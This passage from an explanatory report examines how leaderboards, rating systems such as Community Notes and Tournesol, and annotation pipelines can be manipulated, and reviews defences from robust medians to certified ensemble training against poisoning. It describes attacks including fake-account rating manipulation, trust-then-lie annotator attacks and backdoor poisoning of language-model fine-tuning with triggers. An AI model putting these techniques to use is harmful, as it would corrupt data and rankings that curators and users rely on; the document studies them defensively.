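The calculation assumes that training on one test leaves a model's other scores unchanged. That is doubtful, because scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared 16 AI systems on a large collection of benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 67.1% of the variation in their benchmark scores, but only 32.0% of the variation on individual tasks.

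If training on a test teaches a skill that other tests also require, a developer could rank first by training on fewer tests than the table suggests. If the model only memorises answers, its other scores may not improve and, as Gordienko and colleagues note, may even fall. The 67.1% figure doesn't show which is more likely. Systems may score well on many tests because they are larger or better trained, rather than because practising one test helps with another.

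Overlap between tests also undermines the comparison with voters. If a suite has ten nearly identical tests of arithmetic, arithmetic gets ten votes. Someone who contributes several versions of the same test gains influence much like someone who votes from several accounts.

The researchers also assume that the rival models don't change. If several developers train on the same tests, each has to do more to come first, and the scores become less informative for everyone.

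### How a weak model can change the winner

Under rank-based rules, adding or removing a weak model can reorder the others. Suppose the developer of D in the example enters another model, E, that scores one point lower than D on every test. E has the lowest mean of the five models. D beats E on all five tests and so gains five Borda points, while C beats E on only two. D now has 14 points and C has 12, so D takes first place, even though every score is genuine and the original four models' means, medians and pairwise results haven't changed.

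Arrow's theorem shows that the problem goes beyond the Borda count. It says that with three or more candidates, no rule for turning every possible set of rankings into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- If every voter puts X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how voters order those two.
- No single voter always decides.

Borda counts and mean win rate break the condition about X and Y. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) uses the theorem to study how benchmarks respond to changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding weak models to a rank-based benchmark or making a trivial change to how a test measures performance in a benchmark that averages scores.

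Researchers in the Social Foundations of Computation group examined seven score-based and eleven rank-based benchmarks. The more the tests in a benchmark disagreed about which models were best, the more these irrelevant changes moved the ranking. This is a problem for curators, who usually want a varied set of tests. If all the tests agreed, the ranking would be stable under almost any rule for combining them, but the benchmark would need only one test.

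Pairwise majority avoids this problem for any two models, but it can produce a cycle among three or more. If one test ranks three models X-Y-Z, another Y-Z-X and a third Z-X-Y, then X beats Y on two tests, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so there is no winner. Gordienko and colleagues found no such cycle at the top of BIG-Bench Hard or MMLU. Each had a Condorcet winner, meaning a model that beats every other model in pairwise comparisons.

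HELM, a Stanford project that runs many tests on many models, originally ranked models by mean win rate because its tests had different scales. In 2025, one of its leaderboards switched to the arithmetic mean, partly because mean win rate depends on which models are compared and can change too much when scores change slightly. Gordienko and colleagues later found that mean win rate was the hardest rule to manipulate by training on tests.

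A curator could keep much of that protection by comparing every new model with a fixed list of reference models. A decoy like E would then have no effect, although the choice of reference models would matter more. Artificial Analysis uses a related safeguard for AA-Briefcase, its test of office work, which scores models partly through pairwise comparisons. When a model is added, Artificial Analysis freezes the score it uses for that model in its overall index, so later entrants can't change it.

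### Repeated submissions and the Ladder

Developers can also climb a leaderboard by submitting many versions of a model and using each score to guide the next attempt. Even if the answers are secret, every score reveals a little about them. Someone could submit hundreds of sets of random guesses, keep those that happened to score above average, and combine them. The combination would score well on the leaderboard but do no better than chance on new questions.

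Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a way to reveal less. The curator chooses a step size, η, and then does the following for each submission:

1. Calculate the submission's error rate on the hidden data.
2. If it is lower than the team's best published error rate by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the old rate again.

If the step is 1 percentage point and a team's best error rate is 30%, a submission with 29.4% still gets a published rate of 30%, while one with 28.7% gets 29%. An error rate can fall by a full step only a limited number of times, so a team learns little from submitting over and over.

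With k submissions and n hidden questions, the Ladder keeps the leaderboard's error below roughly

(log(k) / n)^(1/3)

leaving out a constant. No method can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log(k)/n). Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, relied on rounding scores and limiting how often people could submit. The worst-case error of its method grows in proportion to √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √k by 10, but it multiplies the cube root of log(k) by only about 1.26.

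Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its step size automatically. In a simulated attack, Kaggle's method quickly became less accurate as submissions increased, while the Ladder's scores stayed close to the true values. On files submitted to a real Kaggle competition with little overfitting, the two methods' leaderboards didn't differ significantly.

The guarantee is much weaker for the small tests common in AI. For 27 submissions, the formula gives a worst-case error of about 1.5 percentage points with a million hidden questions, but 19 points with 500. Real errors may be much smaller.

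Extra accounts weaken the guarantee too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when one participant has M accounts, the number of hidden questions the Ladder needs to keep the error below ε is roughly proportional to M/ε³, so ten accounts require about ten times as many questions as one. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of each team, so that it doesn't matter who owns which account. Neither version helps if the answers have leaked, or if developers can download the test and score their own models.

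### When the curator changes the tests

The curator of a combined ranking chooses the tests and their weights, and can reorder the models by changing either, without altering any test scores. Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average, so a test with a weight of 15% can change a model's index score by up to 15 points. In the version published in September 2026, 6 points separated the top six models the company listed.

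OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis initially found that Astra performed similarly to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the index. Artificial Analysis then revised the index twice within a week, and by September 9 Astra was tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

| Version | Main changes | Weight on private questions or answers | GPT-6 Astra's result |
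| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.1 (June 2026) | Updated several tests of AI agents | 20% | About level with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 4.2 (September 4) | Added AA-Briefcase and a test on long documents; removed a science test | 40% | 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 4.3 (September) | Added a harder coding test and a test of business software tasks | 45% | 53, joint first and 6 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 5.0 (October) | Replaced several tests and gave four categories equal weight | 60% | 57 on the current index |

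Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests added in version 4.3. It led by 19.2 points on the coding test, which has a weight of 10%, and by about 9 points on the business test, which has a weight of 5%. Together, these leads account for about 2.4 points of the 6-point gap between the two models' overall scores.

Reducing the weight of older tests also helped Astra, which did worse than its predecessor on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks. In version 4.1, GDPval-AA and a simulated banking test apparently made up the whole agents category, which had 34% of the weight. Version 4.2 gave the two tests a combined 15%. The company also changed how it graded some tests, so the new weights don't explain all of the change.

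Artificial Analysis says it held back updates to keep the index stable during recent model launches, then decided that AI was advancing too quickly to wait. In its September 4 announcement, the company says that the new tests are more realistic, that models had nearly mastered the science test it removed, and that a larger private share makes the index harder to game. It had been working on version 5 for months and describes both September updates as parts of that version released early.

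These are good reasons for changing the tests, and nothing suggests that the company meant to favour OpenAI. The timing is still a weakness, because a curator who already has a new model's results can choose among several defensible sets of tests, and readers can't tell whether the results affected the choice. Artificial Analysis publishes its weights and a history of its changes, so outsiders can check them. It could also commit to each new version before a major model comes out, and publish scores for the same models under both the old and new versions.

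Version 5 widened the gap between open and closed models. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome), reports that the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. The article suggests that private tests had removed score inflation caused by training on public questions. But it finds the gap most striking on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which aren't among the private tests. On HLE-Diamond, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. At a weight of 10%, that test alone accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. Much of the wider gap may reflect harder tests of different skills.

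## Aggregation rules that limit one contributor's weight

Suppose nine honest people give an item a score of 5 and a tenth person reports 1,000. The mean is 104.5, but the median is still 5. Accepting only scores from 0 to 10 would also help, because the tenth person could then raise the mean no higher than 5.5. But some quantities that curators combine, such as Bradley–Terry scores, have no natural limits.

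An aggregation rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of dishonest scores that can push its result arbitrarily far. For the mean it is effectively zero, since one dishonest score is enough however many honest people take part. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest, so trimming 10% from each end gives a breakdown point of just over 10%. The median has a breakdown point of 50%.

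When each contributor reports several numbers, such as how much they value each feature of an answer, one way to combine the reports is to take their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) restates a proof that no minority of contributors can move the geometric median arbitrarily far, even by colluding.

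| Rule | Breakdown point | Extra raters needed to match the mean if everyone is honest | Strategyproof? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | Effectively 0% | None | No |
| Trimmed mean (10% from each end) | Just over 10% | 6% | No |
| Median | 50% | 57% | Yes, with an odd number of scores |
| Geometric median | 50% | 27% for two numbers, 5% for ten | No |

The third column assumes a large group of raters whose errors follow a normal distribution. The median needs more raters because it uses only the order of the scores. If honest raters sometimes make very large errors, the median can be more accurate than the mean.

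The trimmed mean isn't strategyproof because a rater can still change which scores the rule discards. If five people report 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and the rule drops the highest and lowest, the result is 30. If the person who believes the answer is 40 reports 60 instead, the rule drops the 60 and keeps the 50, which raises the result to 33.3. The median would stay at 30. With an even number of scores, however, the median can also be manipulated if it is taken as the midpoint of the middle two. If two people report 0 and 1, the result is 0.5, and the first can lower it to 0 by reporting −1.

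The geometric median works as if each contributor pulled the result towards their own report with the same force, so lying changes only the direction of the pull. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' simplest example shows a liar getting the result about 13% closer to what they want, and the researchers prove that in other cases the gain has no upper limit. The largest gains require unusual arrangements of preferences. If many other people report independently, there is usually a limit, which depends on how polarised their preferences are. Liars gain most by exaggerating their position on the most divisive question, and if everyone does this, the other questions hardly affect the result.

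Taking a separate median for each number avoids this incentive, and Kleine Buening and colleagues use such medians in their method for preference training. But the medians may not make sense together. If three people each want to spend a whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero, so none of the budget is spent.

### When most items have few raters

A median's 50% breakdown point applies separately to each item. Suppose 1,000 honest people each rate 20 random videos out of 10,000. The average video gets two ratings, but about 1,350 videos get none, and one dishonest person who rates everything would set their scores alone. Someone who rates everything from three accounts, about 0.3% of the total, would have a majority on every video with two or fewer honest ratings, which is about 68% of them.

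Allouah and colleagues' limit L on how far one voter can move a score is meant for such cases. Neither the mean nor the median obeys it, but a modified median does. It chooses the score z that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − θ_n|

where θ_n is voter n's score and the sum covers everyone who rated the item. Each voter pulls z towards their own score with the same force, as in an ordinary median, while the first term acts like a spring that pulls z back to zero. If N voters all have scores above z, the forces balance at z = N·L. One more voter can stretch the spring by only L.

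With L = 0.1, an item that every voter scores at 5 gets a final score of 0.1 with one voter, 1 with ten and 5 with fifty or more. If the only voter is a saboteur who reports 1,000, the item still gets only 0.1. The drawback is that good items with few ratings stay close to zero.

People also use scales differently, and a harsh rater's 6 may mean the same as a generous rater's 9. The full method, Mehestan, deals with this in four steps:

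1. Stretch each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Compare voters who rated the same items and adjust how far apart each voter's scores are.
3. Use similar comparisons to move each voter's scores up or down.
4. Combine the adjusted scores for each item with the modified median.

Steps 2 and 3 could themselves give one person too much influence, so they use averages that clip extreme values. Each step gets a seventh of the total allowance L, and the proof shows that their combined effect stays within L.

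If all voters agree about the items but use different scales, Mehestan recovers their shared view once each item has more than

(8 / L) · (R / g)²

voters, where R is the gap between the best and worst items and g is the smallest gap between two items of different quality. For items whose true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2, R is 4 and g is 1, so L = 0.1 requires about 1,280 voters per item. Halving L doubles that number.

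The formula is probably very cautious. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when all voters were honest. It improved accuracy when some were malicious and each item had only about 12 honest ratings. But when ratings were scarcest, Mehestan did worse than a plain median of rescaled scores, because too few voters had rated the same items.

### Tournesol

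Tournesol is a Swiss non-profit project in which volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. *Tournesol* (2021) describes an earlier scoring method, which computed each contributor's scores and the overall scores together. Since September 2023 the site has used the Solidago system, which includes an adapted version of Mehestan. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 10,000 active users have made over 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. The average video therefore appears in only about 11 comparisons, some of them by the same person.

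Tournesol sets L at 0.1 and displays scores on a scale from −100 to 100. In the final step, one person with a full vote can move a video from 0 to at most about 10. An account gets a full vote if its email address is from a domain where people can't easily create many accounts, and trusted users can pass on some of their trust by vouching for others. Accounts that nobody trusts still count, but their combined extra weight on each video is limited to two full votes plus 10% of the trusted raters' total. If 20 fully trusted people have rated a video, untrusted accounts can together add at most four votes, however many there are.

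Vouching creates a smaller loophole. Hoang and colleagues prove that a fully trusted user's vouches can add trust worth at most four full votes across all other accounts, so someone who vouched for a large network of their own fake accounts could approach five votes, counting their own.

Tournesol uses roughly the 20th percentile of users' scores instead of the median. A video that half the users love and half hate gets a low score, while one that nearly everyone likes gets a high one. This makes it much easier to lower a video's score than to raise it. Ignoring the pull towards zero, a group needs just over 20% of the votes to drag a score down but more than 80% to drag it up.

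### Caps on each contributor

The simplest limit is a cap on how much each person can supply. If one contributor wrote 2,000 of a collection's 10,000 ratings, a cap of 100 would reduce their share from 20% to 1.2%. It would also discard 1,900 ratings, which may be the only ones on some subjects. The curator could instead keep all 2,000 and give each a twentieth of the normal weight.

A cap on a contributor's total ratings doesn't protect subjects that few others have rated, because the contributor can use all 100 ratings on one of them. Separate caps for each subject would help. One person wrote 73 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so if every question counts equally, that person's questions could change a model's score by up to 2.9 points. A cap of 25 questions per writer would have reduced this to 1 point, but the organisers would have needed to find 48 good replacement questions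 from other writers.

Caps on quantity also do nothing about extreme values, such as the one-day high ranks that count for so much in Tranco.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

Equal weights waste information if some annotators are much more accurate than others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the true answers. Dawid and Skene wrote about errors in patient records, and their method is now commonly used to combine labels.

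It usually starts with the majority's answers and scores each annotator against them. It then works out the answers again, giving more weight to annotators who did well, and repeats both steps until the results settle. In the simplest version, an annotator who is right with probability p gets a weight of

ln(p / (1 − p))

The method gives a weight of 2.2 to someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 to someone who is right 60% of the time, so the first outvotes five of the second. Someone who guesses at random between two labels gets zero. Someone who is right only 20% of the time gets −1.39, which means their votes count for the opposite label, so a saboteur who always gives the wrong label helps the method find the right one.

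*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators, two of them adversarial, with three labels per item. Dawid–Skene got 88.2% of labels right and a majority vote got 81.2%. When mediocre annotators replaced the two adversaries, the figures rose to 88.7% and 85.4%, so the adversaries lowered the majority vote's accuracy by about 4 points and Dawid–Skene's by only half a point. In *STABLEVAL* (2026), Dawid–Skene also had the lowest error with up to 40% adversarial annotators. But every method there ranked the AI systems under test with over 98.8% accuracy, so the choice of rule may matter little if the curator needs only a rough ranking.

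Other models also estimate each item's difficulty. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) replaced the labels of up to half the annotators with random ones. Dawid–Skene generally did better than these models when few annotators were adversarial, and worse when many were.

Random labels are an easy test because someone who answers randomly on everything soon loses weight, but a patient contributor can earn trust first. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) showed that malicious workers can keep a high estimated reliability by agreeing with the majority where the answer is settled and lying only where the vote is close. Someone who answers 190 items correctly and lies on ten looks 95% reliable and gets a weight of 2.94, enough to outvote two honest annotators who are right 80% of the time. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen,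 Yang and colleagues) found that other weighting rules have the same weakness, even if the attacker doesn't know which one the curator uses. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) describes a similar problem with rules that combine numbers instead of labels.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that many of these methods assume annotators make their errors independently. If five annotators collude by copying one another, such a method may treat their agreement as evidence that all five are reliable.

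A curator can make trust harder to abuse by assigning items at random, so that contributors can't choose the ones where the vote is close. Capping weights would also help. If nobody could count as more than 80% reliable, a contributor who earned trust with honest answers and then lied would have the same weight as one honest annotator. However, the cap would also reduce the weight of real experts.

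### Requiring agreement across opposed groups

Reliability weighting treats disagreement as error, but on political questions people may hold different views. In Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta uses a similar algorithm.

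The algorithm learns each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and fits all the ratings with the formula

rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous rater u is, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after the algorithm accounts for the other terms, and it generally has to exceed 0.40.

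To see how this works, picture a graph with raters' viewpoints along the bottom and their ratings up the side. The algorithm draws the best straight line through the points and reads off its height at the centre. If raters at +0.5 all give 1 and raters at −0.5 all give 0, the height is 0.5. Subtracting an average of about 0.17 leaves 0.33, so the note fails. Another thousand supporters at +0.5 wouldn't change the line. If both sides gave 1, the note would score 0.83 and pass. (This leaves out differences in generosity and a correction that pulls estimates towards zero.)

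A group can get around the rule if its accounts appear to have opposing views, since the algorithm estimates an account's viewpoint only from its own ratings. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) simulated this on real data from X. For up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores, fewer than ten extra ratings would have been enough to cross the threshold. The figure was 7.0% if the accounts had only the range of viewpoints that the researchers achieved in simulation. No note whose score was low enough to count as "Not Helpful" could be moved over the threshold with so few ratings. The paper also found that a "Not Helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, because a low rating at one edge of the graph can tilt the line and lift its centre.

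These figures apply only to the core formula. X also looks for accounts that rate the same notes together, and rechecks each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. As a result of the study, X now compares a note's score with one based only on ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the two differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom are on the Community Notes team, don't report how often the attack succeeds against all the safeguards together.

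Blocking a helpful note may be easier than promoting a bad one. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings. The code ignores raters who disagree too often with the final results, but once about 12% of raters consistently voted against helpful notes, they changed those results so much that the filter failed and no helpful notes got through. A coordinated group of about 20% of raters could block every helpful note with one political leaning while barely affecting the rest.

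Requiring agreement can keep helpful notes from being published even when every rater is honest. In most of Truong and colleagues' simulations without dishonest raters, more than 40% of helpful notes went unpublished. In a simpler test where every rater rated every note, the figure was 1.3%, so much of the loss probably comes from having too few ratings. On X, only 7.9% of notes had "Helpful" status in January 2025, though many of the others may not have deserved it.

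### Nine false accounts

Every rule so far counts accounts, so nine false accounts have as much weight as nine honest people. In the example at the start, the dishonest person could open more accounts and report 1,000 from each:

| Rule | 9 honest, 1 false | 9 honest, 9 false | 9 honest, 10 false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 104.5 | 502.5 | 528.7 |
| Trimmed mean (drops one score at each end) | 5 | 502.5 | 531.8 |
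| Median | 5 | 502.5 | 1,000 |
| Modified median with L = 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The median gives complete protection until there are as many false accounts as honest ones, at which point it gives none. The modified median starts further from the honest answer of 5, but it has no such threshold. Each false account adds at most 0.1, so reaching 1,000 would take about 10,000 of them.

Dawid–Skene can fail even more badly than the median. If nine false accounts always give the opposite label to nine accurate annotators, the method cannot determine which group is accurate. With a tenth false account, it would start from the wrong majority, estimate that the honest annotators were nearly always wrong, and treat their votes as evidence for the opposite label. A cap of 100 ratings per person lets someone with ten accounts submit 1,000. Cross-group rules require false accounts on both sides, which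 takes more preparation but not necessarily more accounts.

Tournesol's limit on the combined weight of untrusted accounts is the exception, but it works only because the site has a way to decide which accounts to trust. Without identity checks or something similar, a limit per account can make manipulation harder but can't prevent it.

### The minority objection

Aggregation rules can't separate saboteurs from honest people with unusual views. Suppose four novices and one expert label 100 items, and the novices share a misconception that makes them all wrong on the same 30. Dawid–Skene would estimate that the novices were 100% accurate and the expert only 70%. A majority vote could likewise have overridden some of the best-informed reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam.

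Weighting people by how predictable their ratings are can worsen the skew. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, found that it would give the most weight to committed partisans, because their political views explain nearly all their ratings. Moderates and people whose opinions don't fit on a single left–right scale would lose weight, even though they are often the most thoughtful raters.

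One reply is that the mean is also unfair to minorities, since it gives the most weight to whoever exaggerates most. A median or geometric median gives everyone the same influence, which protects a minority that doesn't exaggerate from one that does. This is a good answer when people disagree about taste, but it doesn't help the expert who argues that the others are wrong.

Goyal and colleagues suggest weighting Community Notes raters by how closely their ratings follow a note's estimated quality after removing the effect of politics. On 45 million real ratings, this method matched the current one's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings, and it was harder to manipulate in simulated attacks. But it estimates quality from the other raters' ratings, so an expert who disagrees with all of them would lose weight here too. The researchers say the method isn't fully strategyproof, and a patient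 contributor could presumably still earn trust and then abuse it.

Tournesol's preference for consensus protects some minorities at the expense of others. A fifth of users can hold down the score of a video they find offensive, but a video that is valuable to only a fifth of users will never score well.

For questions with a right answer, curators can test annotators on difficult items with known answers, so an expert can earn weight without agreeing with the majority. They can also have someone review an item when one annotator strongly disagrees, instead of relying on the aggregation rule, though this takes more work.

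## Training methods that guarantee a limit on one contributor's effect

A median can limit how far one rater moves a score, but a collection of documents has no median. Ordinary training mixes everyone's material into the same weights, and for a large model nobody can calculate the maximum effect one contributor could have had. Two kinds of training provably limit that effect. A developer can train many models on separate parts of the data and use their most common answer, or train one model with enough added noise to mask any single contributor's effect.

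### Voting among models trained on separate data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed the voting method for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. It has three steps:

1. Assign each training item to one of several parts with a hash function, a fixed formula that turns the item into a number. No item goes into two parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with all random choices fixed in advance so that the same part always produces the same model.
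3. Show every model the same input and output the answer with the most votes.

Because an item's number depends only on the item itself, adding or removing one item changes one part, one model and at most one vote.

Suppose the winning answer gets V1 votes and the runner-up gets V2. The proof assumes the worst, which is that anyone who gets a single item into a part controls that part's vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so k corrupted parts can narrow it by at most 2k. The winner is sure to stay ahead if

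V1 − V2 ≥ 2k + 1

Suppose 100 models, each trained on one part of the data, vote 62 to 30, with eight votes for a third answer. The output is safe against 15 corrupted parts, which could at most make the vote 47 to 45, but a sixteenth could tie it at 46. A proof that an output can withstand a given number of corrupted parts is called a certificate. Each output has its own certificate, so the same 100 models might be safe against 15 corrupted parts on one question and none on another.

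More parts allow larger certificates, but each model then trains on less data. Levine and Feizi measured this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs. The last column shows how many training images someone could add or remove with at least half of the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
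| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

On the photographs, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 worsened both the accuracy and the certificates, because the individual models became too inaccurate for their predictions to agree.

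A better voting scheme may not avoid this trade-off. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the largest number of poisoned examples any method can tolerate is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples needed to learn the case being predicted. If that is true, Levine and Feizi's method is already within a constant factor of the best possible, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible.

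The trade-off is much milder if contributors supply only labels for material the developer already trusts. Every model can then learn from all the unlabelled material, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. With the labels split into 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this method was 89% accurate, and the predictions for at least half of the test images would stay the same even if 392 labels were changed. Something similar might work for ratings of answers written by the developer's own model, though this experiment involved only image labels.

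### Assigning contributors instead of documents

A certificate covers only a limited number of corrupted parts. Even a unanimous vote across 100 parts is safe against only 49 corrupted ones. The number one person can corrupt depends on how the developer assigns the data. If the developer assigns documents one at a time, somebody with 250 documents, enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, would reach about 92 of the 100 parts by chance. Someone who knew the hash function could adjust the documents until they covered all 100.

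If everything from one contributor goes into the same part, that person controls at most one vote, whether they supply one document or a million. A certificate against 15 corrupted parts then covers any 15 contributors. It also covers replacing a contributor's material, which is how influence is defined, because the replacement stays in the same part. If the developer instead assigns documents individually, replacing one can count as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another.

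*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies this kind of assignment to federated learning, in which phones or organisations train on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server. It hashes participants' user IDs to divide them into separate groups. With 1,000 participants in 500 groups, the vote provably classified 81% of MNIST test images correctly, whatever 100 malicious participants did. Cao and colleagues point out that a certificate based on the number of poisoned training examples would be useless here, because one participant can poison any number of its own.

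The method needs a record of who contributed each item, and contributors must not be able to change their IDs after registering. It also needs a way to tell whether two IDs belong to different people. In the 62-to-30 example, one person with 16 accounts could affect enough parts to tie the vote. Cao and colleagues note that one powerful computer can imitate many smartphones.

A company that buys data from known vendors can keep such records fairly easily. If there are three vendors and each has its own part, no single vendor can change a unanimous answer, but one vendor could change a two-to-one answer. Web text is much harder to divide this way. If a developer assigns pages by website, a person who comments on 100 sites can still reach up to 100 parts. Documents with several authors are also difficult, since a Wikipedia article's editors may belong to different parts. The developer could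 leave the article out or put all its editors in one part, though the latter may link most of the encyclopedia together.

### Certificates for generated text

Changing an early token in a language model's answer can change everything that follows. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, February 2026) adapts the voting method to deal with this, and distinguishes two guarantees against poisoning within a stated limit. Stability means that the poisoning can't change any token of an answer. Validity means that it can't produce a particular harmful answer, although it might change the wording.

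Validity is usually easier to guarantee. In the 62-to-30 vote, 16 corrupted parts are enough to erase the winner's lead. The third answer has eight votes, and someone would have to corrupt 28 parts to make it win, because moving 27 votes to it from the leader would only tie the two at 35. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm finds this number for any chosen token. For a longer passage, the certificate is limited by the lowest number among its tokens.

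The researchers first tested validity on an agent that chooses which software tool to use. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of a model with one billion weights on each. For the median test request, switching the agent to a different valid tool call would have required changing more than 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data. This assumes that an altered example stays in its original part. A limit of 249 is the highest that 500 parts can guarantee, so the models must have agreed almost unanimously on at least half of the requests.

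A certified tool call can still be wrong. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

The guarantees were weaker in preference training, where Ghitu and Wicker used DPO on 20 parts of Anthropic's dataset of human choices to train three models with about one to four billion weights. Using a voting rule that adds a run-off between the two leading tokens, they certified an average of about eight tokens at the start of each answer as stable against one changed example, and about one token against nine. The proof holds even if an attacker controls a whole part. Putting all of each labeller's ratings in the same part would therefore give the same eight-token protection against one labeller, however many ratings that person supplied, if the models agreed equally often.

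Validity certificates covered 20 to 25 tokens against one change and eight or nine tokens against nine changes. Ghitu and Wicker also report more than 20 tokens against nine changes, but only for a batch of 100 prompts taken together, assuming that the attacker has to spread the changes among them. For a single prompt, the guarantee against nine changes is still only eight or nine tokens.

The researchers also tested a real attack, which trained models to mention a chosen company, person or topic after a trigger. In the three cases where it worked on an ordinary model more than 40% of the time, voting among 20 models cut its success rate to between 1.9% and 5.7%. The certificates can't explain this drop, because the attack poisoned about 10% of the data and probably reached every part. Each voting model trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the ordinary model, so the voting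 models may have learned the backdoor less thoroughly, and perhaps the honest preferences too.

### The cost of running many models

Fine-tuning and setting up the 500 tool-calling models took less than two hours on one graphics processor. A single model answered in 0.3 seconds, but running all 500 in turn took 150 seconds. Running them in parallel on enough processors could cut this to about 0.3 seconds, but every answer would still require computation from 500 models. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share most of their computation and made them about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 examples.

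The models can also vote on whole phrases. With five-token phrases, checking for a harmful answer takes about a fifth of the computation. But the models may split their votes among slightly different phrasings of the same answer.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, train one final model on the ensemble's answers so that the ensemble doesn't have to keep running. They first fine-tune a separate model on each source's data. To generate the answers, they give each possible next token the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, then scale the probabilities up to total 100%. In one test, data from two sources trained models to end their answers with a joke, but each source's data also trained in a different unwanted opening word. The final model kept the joke in 94% of answers and never used either opening word in 320 attempts.

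This rule makes it hard for one source to add a behaviour, but a single source can easily remove one by not teaching it. When only three of four sources taught the joke, it disappeared from all 128 answers. Relaxing the rule to accept a token that any three sources supported brought the joke back in 104 of them. The relaxed rule also let through more bad medical advice as more sources taught it. Of 80 answers, 1 was bad with one bad source, 13 with two and 36 with three. The method doesn't certify a limit on one source's effect, and Narang and colleagues acknowledge that one actor posing as several sources can fake agreement.

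*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require an ensemble. The method follows a single training run and calculates a range that must contain every set of weights that a permitted change to the data could produce. If the range is too wide, the method can't certify an output, even one that is safe.

Nobody appears to have published a certificate of this kind for pretraining a frontier model. Ghitu and Wicker's guarantees cover only fine-tuning, and the models in each ensemble all start from the same pretrained weights. If those weights contain a backdoor, the models may all vote for the output it triggers.

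To extend the voting method to pretraining, a developer would have to divide the pretraining data as well. Splitting 10 trillion tokens into 100 parts leaves 100 billion for each. At about 20 tokens per weight, that suits a model with five billion weights, so the developer would have 100 small models instead of one large one. Voting can correct mistakes that only a few of the models make, but it can't supply knowledge or skills that most of them lack. The developer would also need to know who wrote each page.

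### Limiting influence with differential privacy

Differential privacy can limit a contributor's influence without any voting, if the guarantee covers everything that person supplied. Let D and D′ be two versions of a dataset that differ only in one contributor's material. For any outcome of training, such as a model that recommends a certain company's aircraft,

P(outcome with D) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome with D′) + δ

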